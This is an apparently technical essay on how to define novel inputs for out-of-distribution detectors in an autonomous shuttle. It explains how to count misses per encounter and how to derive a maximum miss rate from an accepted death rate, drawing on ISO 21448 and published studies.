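The shuttle example uses the footnote's figure because it is public and traceable, although the surveys and minimum endogenous mortality both point to a value four or five times lower. A developer who preferred the lower value could divide every rate derived from the target by the same factor. Either figure covers all fatal crashes, including those caused by brake failures and other drivers' mistakes, so only part of it can be allotted to crashes caused by novel inputs that the detector misses.

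## Deciding which novel inputs count and how to count them

A detector's miss rate and false-alarm rate can't be calculated until someone decides which inputs count as novel. Suppose the shuttle's perception model was trained on daytime footage, and its detector raises an alarm on 300 of 1,000 frames recorded at dusk. If dusk counts as novel, the detector missed 700 frames, a miss rate of 70%. If dusk counts as ordinary, all 300 alarms are false, a false-alarm rate of 30%.

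Published results also depend on which inputs count as novel. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector on a standard document benchmark, well below the 0.5 of random guessing. The test counted memos as novel, although the model had been trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of ordinary documents. Balachandran then tested the same model and detector on advertisements, which the training data did not contain, and the AUROC rose to 0.936.

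### Four meanings of "novel"

Researchers have no agreed definition of out-of-distribution data and often leave it implicit, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observe in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*. At least four definitions are in use:

- The input lies outside the training distribution, meaning that the process that produced the training data would hardly ever produce it.
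- The input lies outside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system has approval to operate.
- The input belongs to a class the model does not know, so none of its possible answers is right.
- The model gives a wrong answer, whatever the input looks like. Such an input is "out of model scope".

Hodge and colleagues relate the definitions in a diagram of nested regions. The outermost region, W, is everything the system could meet in the world. The ODD, labelled C, is inside W, and M, the part of the ODD that the model covers, is inside C. M is smaller than C because nobody can collect data on everything. M also has gaps, labelled B, where the data were present but training failed.

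Their example is a traffic-sign detector for a European car. A Chinese sign lies outside C. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside C but may lie outside M. B includes a sign that the model did not learn because its developers tuned training for the best overall score. The last row of the table shows the opposite case, a familiar sign in unfamiliar glare that the model reads correctly.

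| Input | Outside the training distribution | Outside the ODD | Unknown class | Model errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese sign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it names a European sign |
| Rare European sign | Arguable | No | No | Probably |
| Sign that training failed to teach | No | No | No | Yes |
| Known sign in unfamiliar glare, read correctly | Yes | Depends on the ODD | No | No |

The ODD is practical because it is written down, so an engineer can check the rainfall or the shuttle's position against it, and a regulator can read it. But it describes operating conditions, and most surprises happen within those conditions. For example, a pedestrian in a carnival costume on a dry afternoon is inside the shuttle's ODD. The definition also becomes less useful as the ODD grows. For a car approved to drive anywhere, C equals W and nothing lies outside the ODD.

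No document defines the limits of the training distribution. Developers know it only through a finite sample, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that only the training data themselves are unambiguously inside it. The paper illustrates this by brightening CIFAR-10 photographs in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. After the first step, the pictures looked different but the network still classified four out of five correctly, so these accuracies don't establish how bright a picture must be to count as novel.

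### A strange cat and an ordinary frog

Two images from that experiment show why the choice matters for safety. The network still recognised a cat in an image washed out at the strongest brightness, but it mistook a frog in an unaltered test image for a ship.

A detector should flag the cat and not the frog if novelty means distance from the training data, and the reverse if it means model error. For the shuttle, the cat corresponds to a cyclist in dazzling low sun whom the model locates correctly, where an alarm causes a short delay. The frog corresponds to a pedestrian in plain clothes and good light whom the model fails to report, and a detector that works perfectly by the training-distribution definition would let the shuttle drive on.

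### The case for targeting model errors

Guérin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should detect the model's errors. A model's scope is the set of inputs x for which its answer, f(x), equals the correct answer, Ω(x). A perfect monitor raises an alarm on every input outside that set. The scope is specific to each model, so retraining changes it.

They argue that engineers care about unfamiliar inputs only because they expect models to fail on them, which makes novelty a proxy for error. A proxy is useful when the real quantity is hard to measure, but anyone with labelled test data can count a model's errors directly.

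To measure how good the proxy is, the researchers simulated a perfect novelty detector, which used the labels to tell whether each image came from the ordinary or the novel dataset. They tested it on 27 pairings of ordinary and novel datasets, with two networks for each. Even when the novel images belonged to unknown classes, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on ordinary images. It did worse on altered images and on adversarial ones, which someone has manipulated to fool the network. The ranking of six real detectors also changed when the researchers scored them on detecting errors instead of novelty.

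The 7% figure depends on how many novel images the test contained, and it could be far higher on the road. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7% of ordinary images and one image in 1,000 is novel. Among 100,000 images, it would make 100 errors on novel images and about 6,300 on ordinary ones. A perfect novelty detector would catch only the 100, or 1.6% of all errors. This strengthens the argument of Guérin and colleagues, but it also suggests that a novelty detector is the wrong tool for most errors, which better training or a second sensor may prevent.

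The main reply is that developers cannot label errors on inputs they have not collected. Labelling an error requires the input, the correct answer and the model's answer, and for an unforeseen object the developer has none of these. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Guérin co-wrote, keeps model error as the target but concedes much of this point. It notes that monitors exist to deal with unforeseen hazards, and that if developers had examples of those hazards, they would normally add them to the training data. *AP-OOD* (2026) likewise notes that novel data fully representative of what a system will meet are hard to find, and *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) calls it a basic fact that engineers cannot anticipate every failure on novel inputs.

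Model error alone cannot define novelty, because a specification has to cover inputs that have no error label. Developers can instead define novelty by features that a person can recognise without running the model. This does not make novelty the final measure of success, so developers can also record in every test whether the model erred.

Error is also an imperfect measure of harm. If the model mistakes a van for a small truck, the shuttle brakes just the same. Sinha and colleagues recommend judging the competence of the whole system, and would allow a measure such as how well a delivery drone lands. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) similarly defines a robot as out of distribution when it performs its task worse than a bound that held for its training environments. This suits a robot that can make some bad attempts without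 serious harm, but the shuttle would have to come close to hitting people before there was enough evidence that it was out of distribution.

### What the scores measure

Even when novelty is clearly defined, detectors may not measure it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that the common methods cannot do so reliably. Neither a large feature distance nor low confidence establishes that an input comes from a different distribution. Inputs from a different distribution can also receive high confidence. A classifier of cats and dogs learns only the features that separate the two, so it may confidently label an airplane a dog if the airplane happens to share the features it uses to identify dogs.

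A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. When it was given images of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped with those of cats, and a feature-distance detector reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Confidence can also be low for images that aren't novel. Some ordinary photographs contain several objects and have several correct labels, which rightly lowers the network's confidence. Confidence-based methods separated these photographs from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

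Detection improves slowly as models get larger. Li and colleagues estimated the best achievable performance by training a linear classifier on features of both ordinary and novel images, which a real detector could not do. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult pair of datasets. They call the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 irreducible, which is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

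Balachandran presents the document study as complementary to this critique. The memo result came from a mistake in building the test, which the right protocol removes, whereas Li and colleagues describe a limit that remains even when the test is sound. Balachandran's corrected tests support their claim. In 19 settings, a classifier with access to the labels separated novel from ordinary inputs with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it.

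Li and colleagues also disagree with Guérin and colleagues about what a detector should determine. Li and colleagues want the probability that an input comes from another distribution, while Guérin and colleagues want to know whether the model is wrong. In the case of the photographs with several objects, an alarm on an ordinary but ambiguous picture is a mistake if the detector is meant to find inputs from another distribution, but it may be useful if the aim is to catch the model's errors. For the shuttle, whether the model is wrong is closer to what matters. A detector that measures something else can still be useful, provided the developer counts its misses against a safety-based definition and doesn't assume that a high score means danger.

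Li and colleagues consider training the model with an extra class for "anything else". They taught a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice. The extra class works only if its examples resemble the novel inputs the system will receive, and Li and colleagues name autonomous driving as a case where each unexpected input is different. An analysis of hazards is still a better source of examples than whichever image collections are easy to download.

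### From hazards to a list of inputs

ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of the intended functionality, deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, the shuttle's camera may work perfectly while the model fails to detect a person. The standard defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that makes the system react in a way that leads to hazardous behaviour.

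The search can start from the harm and work backwards. The shuttle could hit a person because it does not brake, and it might not brake because the model fails to detect the person. The engineers then look for possible causes of that failure, such as unusual clothing or posture, a partly hidden body, poor light or a dirty lens. They find candidates in accident reports, test drives and the known weaknesses of cameras. For each one, they ask whether it can occur in the ODD, whether the resulting error could hurt anyone, and whether another safeguard already deals with it.

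| Condition | Possible consequence | On the detector's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a bulky carnival costume | The model reports no person | Yes |
| Person lying on the road | The model reports a harmless flat object | Yes |
| Low sun reflected by a wet road | The model loses sight of people in dark clothes | Yes |
| Heavy snow, outside the ODD | The model becomes unreliable | No, if a separate weather check stops the service |
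| New mural on a wall beside the route | None for driving | No |

The mural is probably as unlike the training images as the costume, but it does not count because it is not dangerous. Hodge and colleagues note that an out-of-distribution input is not necessarily unsafe. The snow is dangerous, but another part of the system handles it, so it would count only if that part could fail unnoticed.

The score does not identify which entry on the list the shuttle has met. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that several detectors separated novel inputs from ordinary ones well but gave heavily overlapping scores to different kinds of novel input. The score alone is therefore not enough to choose between a gentle stop for glare and a hard stop for a person on the road.

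The list contains only what somebody thought of. ISO 21448 distinguishes known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones and requires evidence that the risk from both is acceptably low. The shuttle's list therefore needs a last entry for any other person, animal, vehicle or obstacle of a kind absent from the training data. Engineers can test the named entries by staging them, but they can't stage everything the last entry covers. Experiments are needed to find out whether a threshold tuned on known threats also works on unknown ones.

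### Frames, encounters, hours and patients

The detector scores individual frames, but the accepted risk is measured in deaths per hour. The shuttle's camera produces 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, so an accepted risk of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour works out to 2.8 × 10⁻¹² deaths per frame. This number is not useful as a limit on misses, because almost all frames show an ordinary road and the risk from novelty is concentrated in the few seconds when something unfamiliar is in the way.

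A better unit for counting misses is the encounter, meaning one meeting with a novel situation. Suppose an unfamiliar object is in view for 2 seconds (20 frames) before the shuttle reaches it. At its 5% false-alarm threshold, the invented detector misses 28% of such frames. If misses in successive frames were independent, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.28²⁰, or about 1 in 100 billion, and a developer who assumed independence would consider the problem solved.

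But successive frames are similar, so a detector that misses a costume in one frame will probably miss it in the next. Suppose that 20% of novel objects never trigger an alarm, and that the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each of the others in any given frame. The miss rate per frame is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10, which is again 28%. The miss rate per encounter is almost exactly 20%, some 20 billion times the first answer. Recording more frames per second would not bring it below 20%.

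The alarm also has to come in time. If the shuttle needs 1.5 seconds to stop, only an alarm in the first 5 of the 20 frames prevents a collision. If frames were independent, the chance of missing the object in all five would be 0.17%. In the example where the detector misses some objects in every frame, it is still 20%.

Per-frame rates are also flawed because long encounters dominate them. Suppose a detector is tested on ten encounters. In one, an odd-looking parked trailer is in view for a minute, and the detector flags all 600 frames. In each of the other nine, a person steps out and is in view for one second, and the detector misses all 10 frames. The per-frame miss rate is 13% (90 of 690 frames), but the detector has missed nine of the ten encounters, including every one with a person.

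To get from encounters to hours, the developer multiplies by how often encounters happen:

missed encounters per hour = novel encounters per hour × miss rate per encounter

If the shuttle meets a novel situation once every 100 hours, a miss rate of 20% per encounter means one missed encounter every 500 hours. Most of these would hurt nobody, so the rate of harm would be lower. The 100-hour figure is an assumption, and a developer would have to estimate it from driving records using the same definition of novelty.

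False alarms need a different conversion. The average number of ordinary frames with an alarm is 36,000 times the per-frame rate (novel frames are too few to matter here), and this holds however the alarms cluster. At a rate of 1 in 36,000, there is one such frame per hour on average. If alarms were independent, 63% of hours would contain at least one. If they came in runs of 50 frames, perhaps because a reflection lasts 5 seconds, there would be one run every 50 hours, and only about 2% of hours would contain one. Passengers notice stops, so the useful quantity is

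false stops per hour = 36,000 × false-alarm rate per frame ÷ average number of frames in a run

Clustering reduces the number of stops, but it also removes the protection against misses that repeated frames seemed to offer. The average run length has to be estimated from recorded drives. Statistical methods can account for correlated frames when setting the threshold, but they don't determine which unit to count.

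In medicine, the natural unit for counting is often the patient. Suppose a detector checks each of the 300 images in a scan and has a false-alarm rate of 1% per image. About 95% of patients would have at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent, but only 1% would if the alarms always affected every image in a scan together. A hospital that sends every flagged patient for a second scan needs to know the rate per patient, which it can't work out from the rate per image alone.

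Some detectors score batches of inputs instead of single inputs. SafeML, the method that Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues develop in *Keep your Distance*, measures the statistical distance between a batch and the training data. The error rate of such a method is per batch. Farhad and colleagues calculate how many samples a reliable comparison needs, since too few make the test weak and too many slow the system down. The shuttle's camera would take 10 seconds to fill a batch of 100 frames, and at 15 km/h the shuttle would travel 42 metres in that time. A detector with this delay could reveal a lens that is slowly getting dirty, but it would be too slow to respond to a person on the road.

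### The definition in the specification

A specification should define novelty and its unit precisely enough that two people watching the same recording would count the same encounters. For the shuttle it could read:

1. A novel encounter is a period of driving in which a condition on the hazard list is present, or in which a person, animal, vehicle or obstacle of a kind absent from the training data is in the shuttle's path or could enter it.
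2. It begins when the object or condition first becomes visible to the camera within 40 metres, and ends when the shuttle has passed it or the path is clear.
3. The detector catches the encounter if it raises an alarm early enough for the shuttle to stop before a collision. Otherwise it misses the encounter, even if it raises an alarm later.
4. All other driving within the ODD is ordinary. A false stop is a stop that the detector causes during ordinary driving, and it counts once however many frames carry an alarm.
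5. For every novel encounter in a test, the record states whether the perception model erred and whether the error could have led to harm.

Under this definition, the dazzled cyclist counts as novel even when the model locates him correctly, because low sun is on the hazard list. Failing to flag him is then a harmless miss, which the fifth clause separates from dangerous ones. The overlooked pedestrian in plain clothes does not count as novel. That failure is no less serious, but it counts toward the perception model's own error rate, which needs a separate share of the accepted risk. Leaving it out of both the novelty misses and the perception errors would make the shuttle look safer than it is.

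People will still disagree about which inputs are "of a kind absent from the training data." Guérin and colleagues describe a benchmark whose builders asked two people to label images independently and kept only those that both considered novel. That gives an unambiguous test set but discards the borderline cases, which a shuttle will still encounter. The developer should keep these cases and report the miss rate twice, once counting them as novel and once not.

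## Turning the accepted risk into a maximum miss rate

A missed encounter causes harm only if the shuttle then acts dangerously and that action hurts someone. The maximum miss rate therefore depends on how often novel encounters happen and how often a missed one leads to harm.

### The chain from a novel encounter to a death

The death rate from missed novelty is the product of four factors:

deaths per hour = novel encounters per hour × miss rate × probability of a wrong action after a miss × probability of a death after a wrong action

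A wrong action is one that could hurt someone, such as driving on towards a person whom the perception model has failed to report. The developer sets the left side equal to the risk budget, which is the share of the accepted risk allotted to missed novelty, and solves for the miss rate:

maximum miss rate = risk budget ÷ (novel encounters per hour × probability of a wrong action × probability of a death)

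The product in brackets is the death rate that novel encounters would cause without a detector. If that rate is within the budget, the shuttle does not need a detector to stay within it.

An annex to ISO 21448 contains a similar calculation, in which the accepted rate of a harm equals the rate of a hazardous behaviour multiplied by three probabilities, which cover exposure to a dangerous situation, failure to control it and the severity of the result. Solving this equation gives the tolerable rate of the behaviour. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, object that the annex makes each probability conditional only on the step just before it rather than on all earlier steps. For the shuttle, the probability of a death has to come from wrong actions that follow a missed novel encounter, not from wrong actions in general.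 A shuttle that brakes late for a person it has recognised still slows down before the impact, while one that has not recognised the person may not slow down at all.

### The shuttle's limit

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted risk for the whole vehicle | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | EU footnote |
| Share allotted to missed novelty | One tenth, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour | Assumption |
| Novel encounters | 1 per 100 hours | Assumption |
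| Wrong action after a miss | 1 in 10 | Assumption |
| Death after a wrong action | 1 in 1,000 | Assumption |

Without a detector, novel encounters would cause 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, ten times the accepted risk for the whole vehicle. The detector has to reduce this to 10⁻⁸, so it may miss at most 1% of novel encounters.

A fleet of 1,500 shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year, would have 60,000 novel encounters a year. A detector that just met the limit would miss 600 of them, and 60 of those would lead to wrong actions. The fleet would cause 0.06 deaths a year from missed novelty, or about one every 17 years, compared with six a year without a detector.

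The hypothetical detector misses 20% of encounters at its 5% false-alarm threshold, which is far too many. It would allow 2 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, twice the accepted risk from all causes.

The calculation also treats every caught encounter as harmless. If the shuttle failed to stop safely in 1 of 200 caught encounters, and those failures were as dangerous as misses, they would use up half the budget and the maximum miss rate would fall to about 0.5%. Harm from needless stops needs its own share of the accepted risk.

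An engineer could not use ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in vehicle electronics, to derive the hundredfold risk reduction that the shuttle needs. According to *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum et al., 2024), the standard does not state the acceptance criteria behind its safety levels or how much risk reduction those levels require.

### How far the limit moves

Because the limit is a simple quotient, an error in any input changes it in proportion.

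| Change to the inputs | Risk without a detector, per hour | Maximum miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁶ | 1% |
| Ten times more encounters | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% |
| Ten times fewer encounters | 10⁻⁷ | 10% |
| A hundred times fewer encounters | 10⁻⁸ | 100%: no detector needed for this budget |
| Wrong action after half of all misses | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% |
| Accepted risk five times lower | 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% |

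The inputs are too uncertain to support a limit of exactly 1% for the shuttle, because their errors can compound. If all three factors in the divisor were really three times their estimates, the true limit would be 0.04%, and if all three were a third of their estimates, it would be 27%. Errors that large are unlikely to all fall in the same direction if they are independent. If each factor has a 95% chance of lying between a third of its estimate and three times its estimate, and the independent errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the limit has a 95% chance of lying between 0.15% and 6.7%.

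It is better for a public authority to set the acceptable death rate and require each manufacturer to derive the detector's miss rate for its own route. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that the authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies, and that engineers then test the system against that probability. This division of labour is sensible because only the first task is a value judgement. But if the authority set the miss rate itself at 1%, a shuttle on a route with ten times as many novel encounters as another would pass the same test and cause ten times as many deaths.

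### Estimating the inputs

Reviewers estimate the encounter rate by watching recorded drives and counting the encounters that meet the written definition of novel. Ten encounters in 1,000 hours would give the shuttle's assumed rate. The 95% confidence interval for a count of ten runs from about 4.8 to 18.4, so the maximum miss rate could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2.1%, even if everything else were certain.

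That interval accounts only for random variation. The count will be too low if reviewers overlook encounters, or if nobody recorded drives in winter or during the carnival. A developer with only ordinary data has no estimate of the proportion of novel inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) notes that, without novel data, this proportion could be any value from zero up to, but not including, one.

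The rate also depends on how the shuttle drives. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, point out that an automated vehicle's decisions affect which situations it meets later. Putze and colleagues give route planning as an example. If the operator reroutes the shuttle past a market, the old count no longer applies. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) uses different rates of meeting pedestrians for urban roads and highways. A shuttle's developer could similarly set a separate rate for each stretch of the route.

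Another option is to estimate the rate during operation. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses an out-of-distribution detector and a model of the detector's uncertainty to estimate the probability that the data have shifted. This estimate is an input to an event tree, a diagram that traces an initial event forward to its possible outcomes. This method could reveal a change of season, but not the kinds of encounters that the detector always misses.

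Engineers can estimate the probability of a wrong action by testing the shuttle with the detector switched off. They stage encounters with dummies, or replay recorded ones in simulation, and count how often the shuttle acts dangerously. They should not count every perception error, since many are harmless. *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety case for perception components, uses measures that count only hazardous misperceptions.

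Injury is the best-documented part of the chain, because crash records relate impact speed to the chance of death. The probability of a death also depends on how often a wrong action ends in a collision, and crash records omit cases where the person stepped aside. The developer needs simulations or near-miss records for those cases.

The encounter rate is the weakest input. A developer who doesn't know how often a miss causes a wrong action can assume that it always does. This assumption reduces the limit to 0.1%, but it cannot be too optimistic. The encounter rate has no useful upper bound to assume in the same way, and staging more encounters in a test does not show how often they happen on the road.

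### Different limits for different kinds of novelty

A harm usually has several possible causes, and Putze and colleagues criticise the ISO annex for not summing over them. In their example, plates of ice fall from a truck, and an automated car behind it could be hit because it followed too closely or because it swerved badly when the ice fell. They calculate an upper bound on the probability of harm by adding the contributions of all known chains of events.

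The same applies to the shuttle, because a single miss rate can hide an important difference between people and objects. Suppose nine in ten novel encounters involve objects such as debris, and one in ten involves a person. A tenth of misses lead to a wrong action in both cases, but a wrong action is fatal 1 time in 10,000 with objects and about 1 time in 110 with people. Averaged over all encounters, the probability that a wrong action is fatal is still 1 in 1,000, so the overall limit is still 1%.

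Now suppose the detector misses 0.5% of the objects and 5.5% of the people. Its overall miss rate is 1%, yet it causes about 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, five times the budget. The developer therefore needs a separate limit for people. If the detector misses 5% of the objects, it may miss no more than about 0.6% of the people. A detector that met this limit would be safer than the first, even with a much higher overall miss rate.

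### Dividing the accepted risk among causes

A fault tree helps decide how much of the accepted risk to allot to missed novelty. It starts with an unwanted event, here a death, and works back to the failures that could cause it. If any one of several failures is enough to cause the event, their rates add up, at least approximately if they are rare. If several failures have to happen together, their joint probability is the first failure's probability multiplied by each later one's probability given those before it. The branch for missed novelty is of this second type, and the risk chain is its formula.

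At the top of the tree, the rates add up, so the shares cannot total more than the accepted risk. An invented division for the shuttle might be:

| Cause of death | Share | Deaths per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by other road users | 40% | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Perception errors on ordinary inputs | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Faults in brakes, steering and computers | 10% | 10⁻⁸ |
| Missed novelty | 10% | 10⁻⁸ |
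| Other causes, including needless stops, and a reserve | 20% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The manufacturer has little control over the first row and should base it on accident records. It can divide the rest equally, as aviation regulators did for their 100 assumed failure conditions. This is simple, but some risks are harder to reduce than others. A more economical rule is to move budget between causes until preventing one more death costs the same for each. If a better detector would be very expensive and better brakes cheap, the manufacturer could move half of the brakes' share to missed novelty, which would raise the maximum miss rate to 1.5%.

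ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle's acceptance criterion down into requirements for its components, but Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) complain that it is vague about how to do this. Their paper, *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describes the safety work for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams without the driver having to watch the road.

In one of their examples, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors failed 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the failure probabilities at 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. Multiplying probabilities, which assumes that the sensors fail independently, gives a 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ chance that at least two fail together. Testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to support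 that figure. The calculation therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of 100, but its result could be wrong if the failures are not independent.

They assume independence because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar, which work in different ways. But if one encounter in 1,000 caused all three to fail at once, the system would fail about 90 times as often as calculated, and a test of 1,000 encounters would have a 37% chance of containing no such case. There is therefore too little test data to justify the assumption. It is even harder to justify for the shuttle, because its detector and perception model use the same camera image.

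### Budgets by severity

A target for deaths doesn't cover injuries. Warg and colleagues propose a quantitative risk norm that divides consequences into classes, from frightening near misses to deaths, and sets a maximum frequency for each class. Engineers then sort all possible incidents into types and estimate how often each type leads to each consequence. In an invented example, 70% of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. The combined contributions of all incident types have to stay below the limit for each class, and each type's permitted frequency becomes a safety requirement.

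Warg and colleagues start from incidents because nobody can list every situation that an automated vehicle might meet. A list of incident types can be complete by definition, for example if it covers every object the vehicle could hit and every impact speed. This works well for novelty because hitting an unforeseen object still counts as an incident. Even with the norm, the developer still needs the risk chain to work out how many of these incidents come from missed novelty.

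Suppose a regulator also set limits of 10⁻⁶ severe injuries and 10⁻⁵ light injuries per hour, and the manufacturer allotted a tenth of each to missed novelty. Without a detector, the shuttle takes a wrong action once in 1,000 hours. With invented injury rates, the limits would be:

| Consequence | Budget per hour | Share of wrong actions | Maximum miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light injury | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 20 | 2% |
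| Severe injury | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 50 | 0.5% |
| Death | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |

The detector has to meet the limit in the strictest row, so severe injuries would set the limit. But the shuttle example keeps the 1% limit because the EU footnote gives a figure only for deaths.

*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos et al., 2026) also uses limits for several levels of injury, and simulations of a jaywalking pedestrian and a rear-end collision showed safety benefits from using several levels. The framework derives constraints on how the vehicle drives from such limits. This suggests that the shuttle could drive more slowly where unfamiliar objects are likely, instead of using a better detector. If driving more slowly halved the probability of a death after a wrong action, the maximum miss rate would double to 2%.

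A risk budget can also be divided unfairly. Warg and colleagues warn that a low total risk would hardly justify a design in which all the permitted deaths are of children because children are harder to avoid. The same objection applies to a detector whose misses mostly involve wheelchair users.

### When the detector and the model fail together

In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) built a similar risk calculation for a simulated car that brakes if an object detector reports an obstacle or an out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm. Both networks were trained on images with little or no rain, and eight of the ten rain levels in the dataset counted as novel.

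The calculation covers two hazardous events, which are that neither component triggers the brakes when there is an obstacle, or that the car brakes when there is none. Yuhas and Easwaran multiplied the probability of each event by a severity, 3 for failing to brake and 1 for braking needlessly, and added the results. They treated a detector's late response as no response. Response time was a constraint because both networks had to share a small processor, so they chose the image sizes and thresholds together.

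At four images per second, the best design without an out-of-distribution detector had a risk score of 0.6337, and the best design with one scored 0.2104. Yuhas and Easwaran report a risk reduction of 42.3%, but that is the absolute difference between the scores, 0.4233, and the relative reduction is 67%. The comparison is reasonable in that they optimised both designs and kept the processor load about the same. But the scores are per image, for a dataset in which most images were rainy, so they don't measure how many deaths per hour the detector would prevent. Most of the remaining risk came from needless braking, which implies that more than one image in ten triggered the brakes, too often for a real car to be drivable.

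The calculation also assumes that results for successive images are independent, that whether the out-of-distribution detector finishes late doesn't depend on what its result would have been, and that the two networks' results are independent when both finish in time. Yuhas and Easwaran concede that the assumption about successive images is unrealistic, since the weather rarely changes from one image to the next.

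The assumption that the two networks fail independently is more important. The paper justifies it by training the networks separately, but both learned from the same video clips and receive the same image. Suppose the object detector misses 10% of obstacles and the other detector gives no warning for 10% of them. The car then fails to brake for 1% of obstacles if the failures are independent, but for 10% if they always coincide.

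Assuming independence can also make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose 80% of images with obstacles are rainy. The out-of-distribution detector flags 90% of the rainy images and none of the clear ones, while the object detector misses obstacles in 50% of the rainy images and 5% of the clear ones. Overall, the out-of-distribution detector doesn't flag 28% of the images and the object detector fails on 41%, so both would fail on 11.5% if their failures were independent. If their failures are independent only within each kind of weather, both fail on 5%. The rate is lower because the out-of-distribution detector raises its alarms in the rain, where the object detector makes most of its errors, and this overlap is what makes the out-of-distribution detector useful.

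The shuttle's 1% limit similarly assumes that a wrong action is as likely after a miss as in any other novel encounter. If the model would cause a wrong action in a tenth of novel encounters, and every miss were among that tenth, a 1% miss rate would cause 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, which is the accepted risk for the whole vehicle.

The developer can avoid this assumption by applying the 1% limit only to novel encounters in which the shuttle would otherwise take a wrong action. One such encounter occurs per 1,000 hours, and 1 in 1,000 misses causes a death, so missing 1% of these encounters gives the budget of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. This holds even if the detector and the model tend to fail together. However, only a tenth of staged encounters are now relevant, which makes it harder to prove that the detector meets the limit.

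### Average risk and rare severe events

The risk chain gives an average over many hours and people. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, call this macroscopic risk and distinguish it from microscopic risk, the risk in a single scene or scenario. They argue that developers have to consider both. ISO 21448, as Putze and colleagues quote it, also requires both that the remaining risk meet the acceptance criteria and that no known scenario pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users.

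An average can easily hide such a scenario. Suppose one in 1,000 novel encounters involves a person in a carnival costume that the detector never flags. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to the miss rate, so the shuttle could still meet its limit. But a person in that costume would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed in each encounter, which is 100 times the average risk with a detector that misses 1% of novel encounters.

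*On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Vasiliuk, 2025) criticises average risk because it does not account for rare events with severe consequences, even one of which can destroy trust in a model. The paper argues that performance on novel inputs depends on how common they are and on how many inputs the model processes. It therefore proposes assessing the expected maximum risk, which is the worst result expected in a sample of limited size.

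The number of inputs matters because rare events become likely with enough opportunities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same reasoning for harmful answers from language models. If a random query has probability *p* of exceeding some risk threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* random queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a shuttle that just meets its budget of 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, the chance of at least one death from missed novelty in ten years is 0.04%. For a fleet of 1,500 equally safe shuttles, it is about 45%.

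The expected maximum can also differ between systems with the same average. Suppose one fleet has 10⁻⁸ crashes per hour, each killing one person, and another has 10⁻⁹ crashes per hour, each killing ten. Both average 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. For a single shuttle over ten years, the expected number of deaths in the worst crash is 0.0004 in both cases. For 1,500 shuttles, it is 0.45 in the first fleet and 0.58 in the second. With a hundred times as many hours, it approaches 1 and 10, respectively.

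Vasiliuk is right that the scale of deployment matters, but the expected maximum is a poor target on its own. Over enough hours it approaches the worst possible harm, however rare, so for a very large fleet, making crashes rarer barely lowers it. The average is still the better basis for the shuttle's limit, and the expected maximum is a useful check on what the operator should be prepared for.

His analysis also gives a reason not to put too much effort into the detector. He finds that in common image benchmarks, errors on ordinary inputs often account for most of the overall risk, and detection becomes redundant in some conditions. If the shuttle's ordinary perception errors caused 5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, halving them would save five times as many lives as halving the detector's miss rate from 1% to 0.5%.

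### Whether severe harms need a stricter budget

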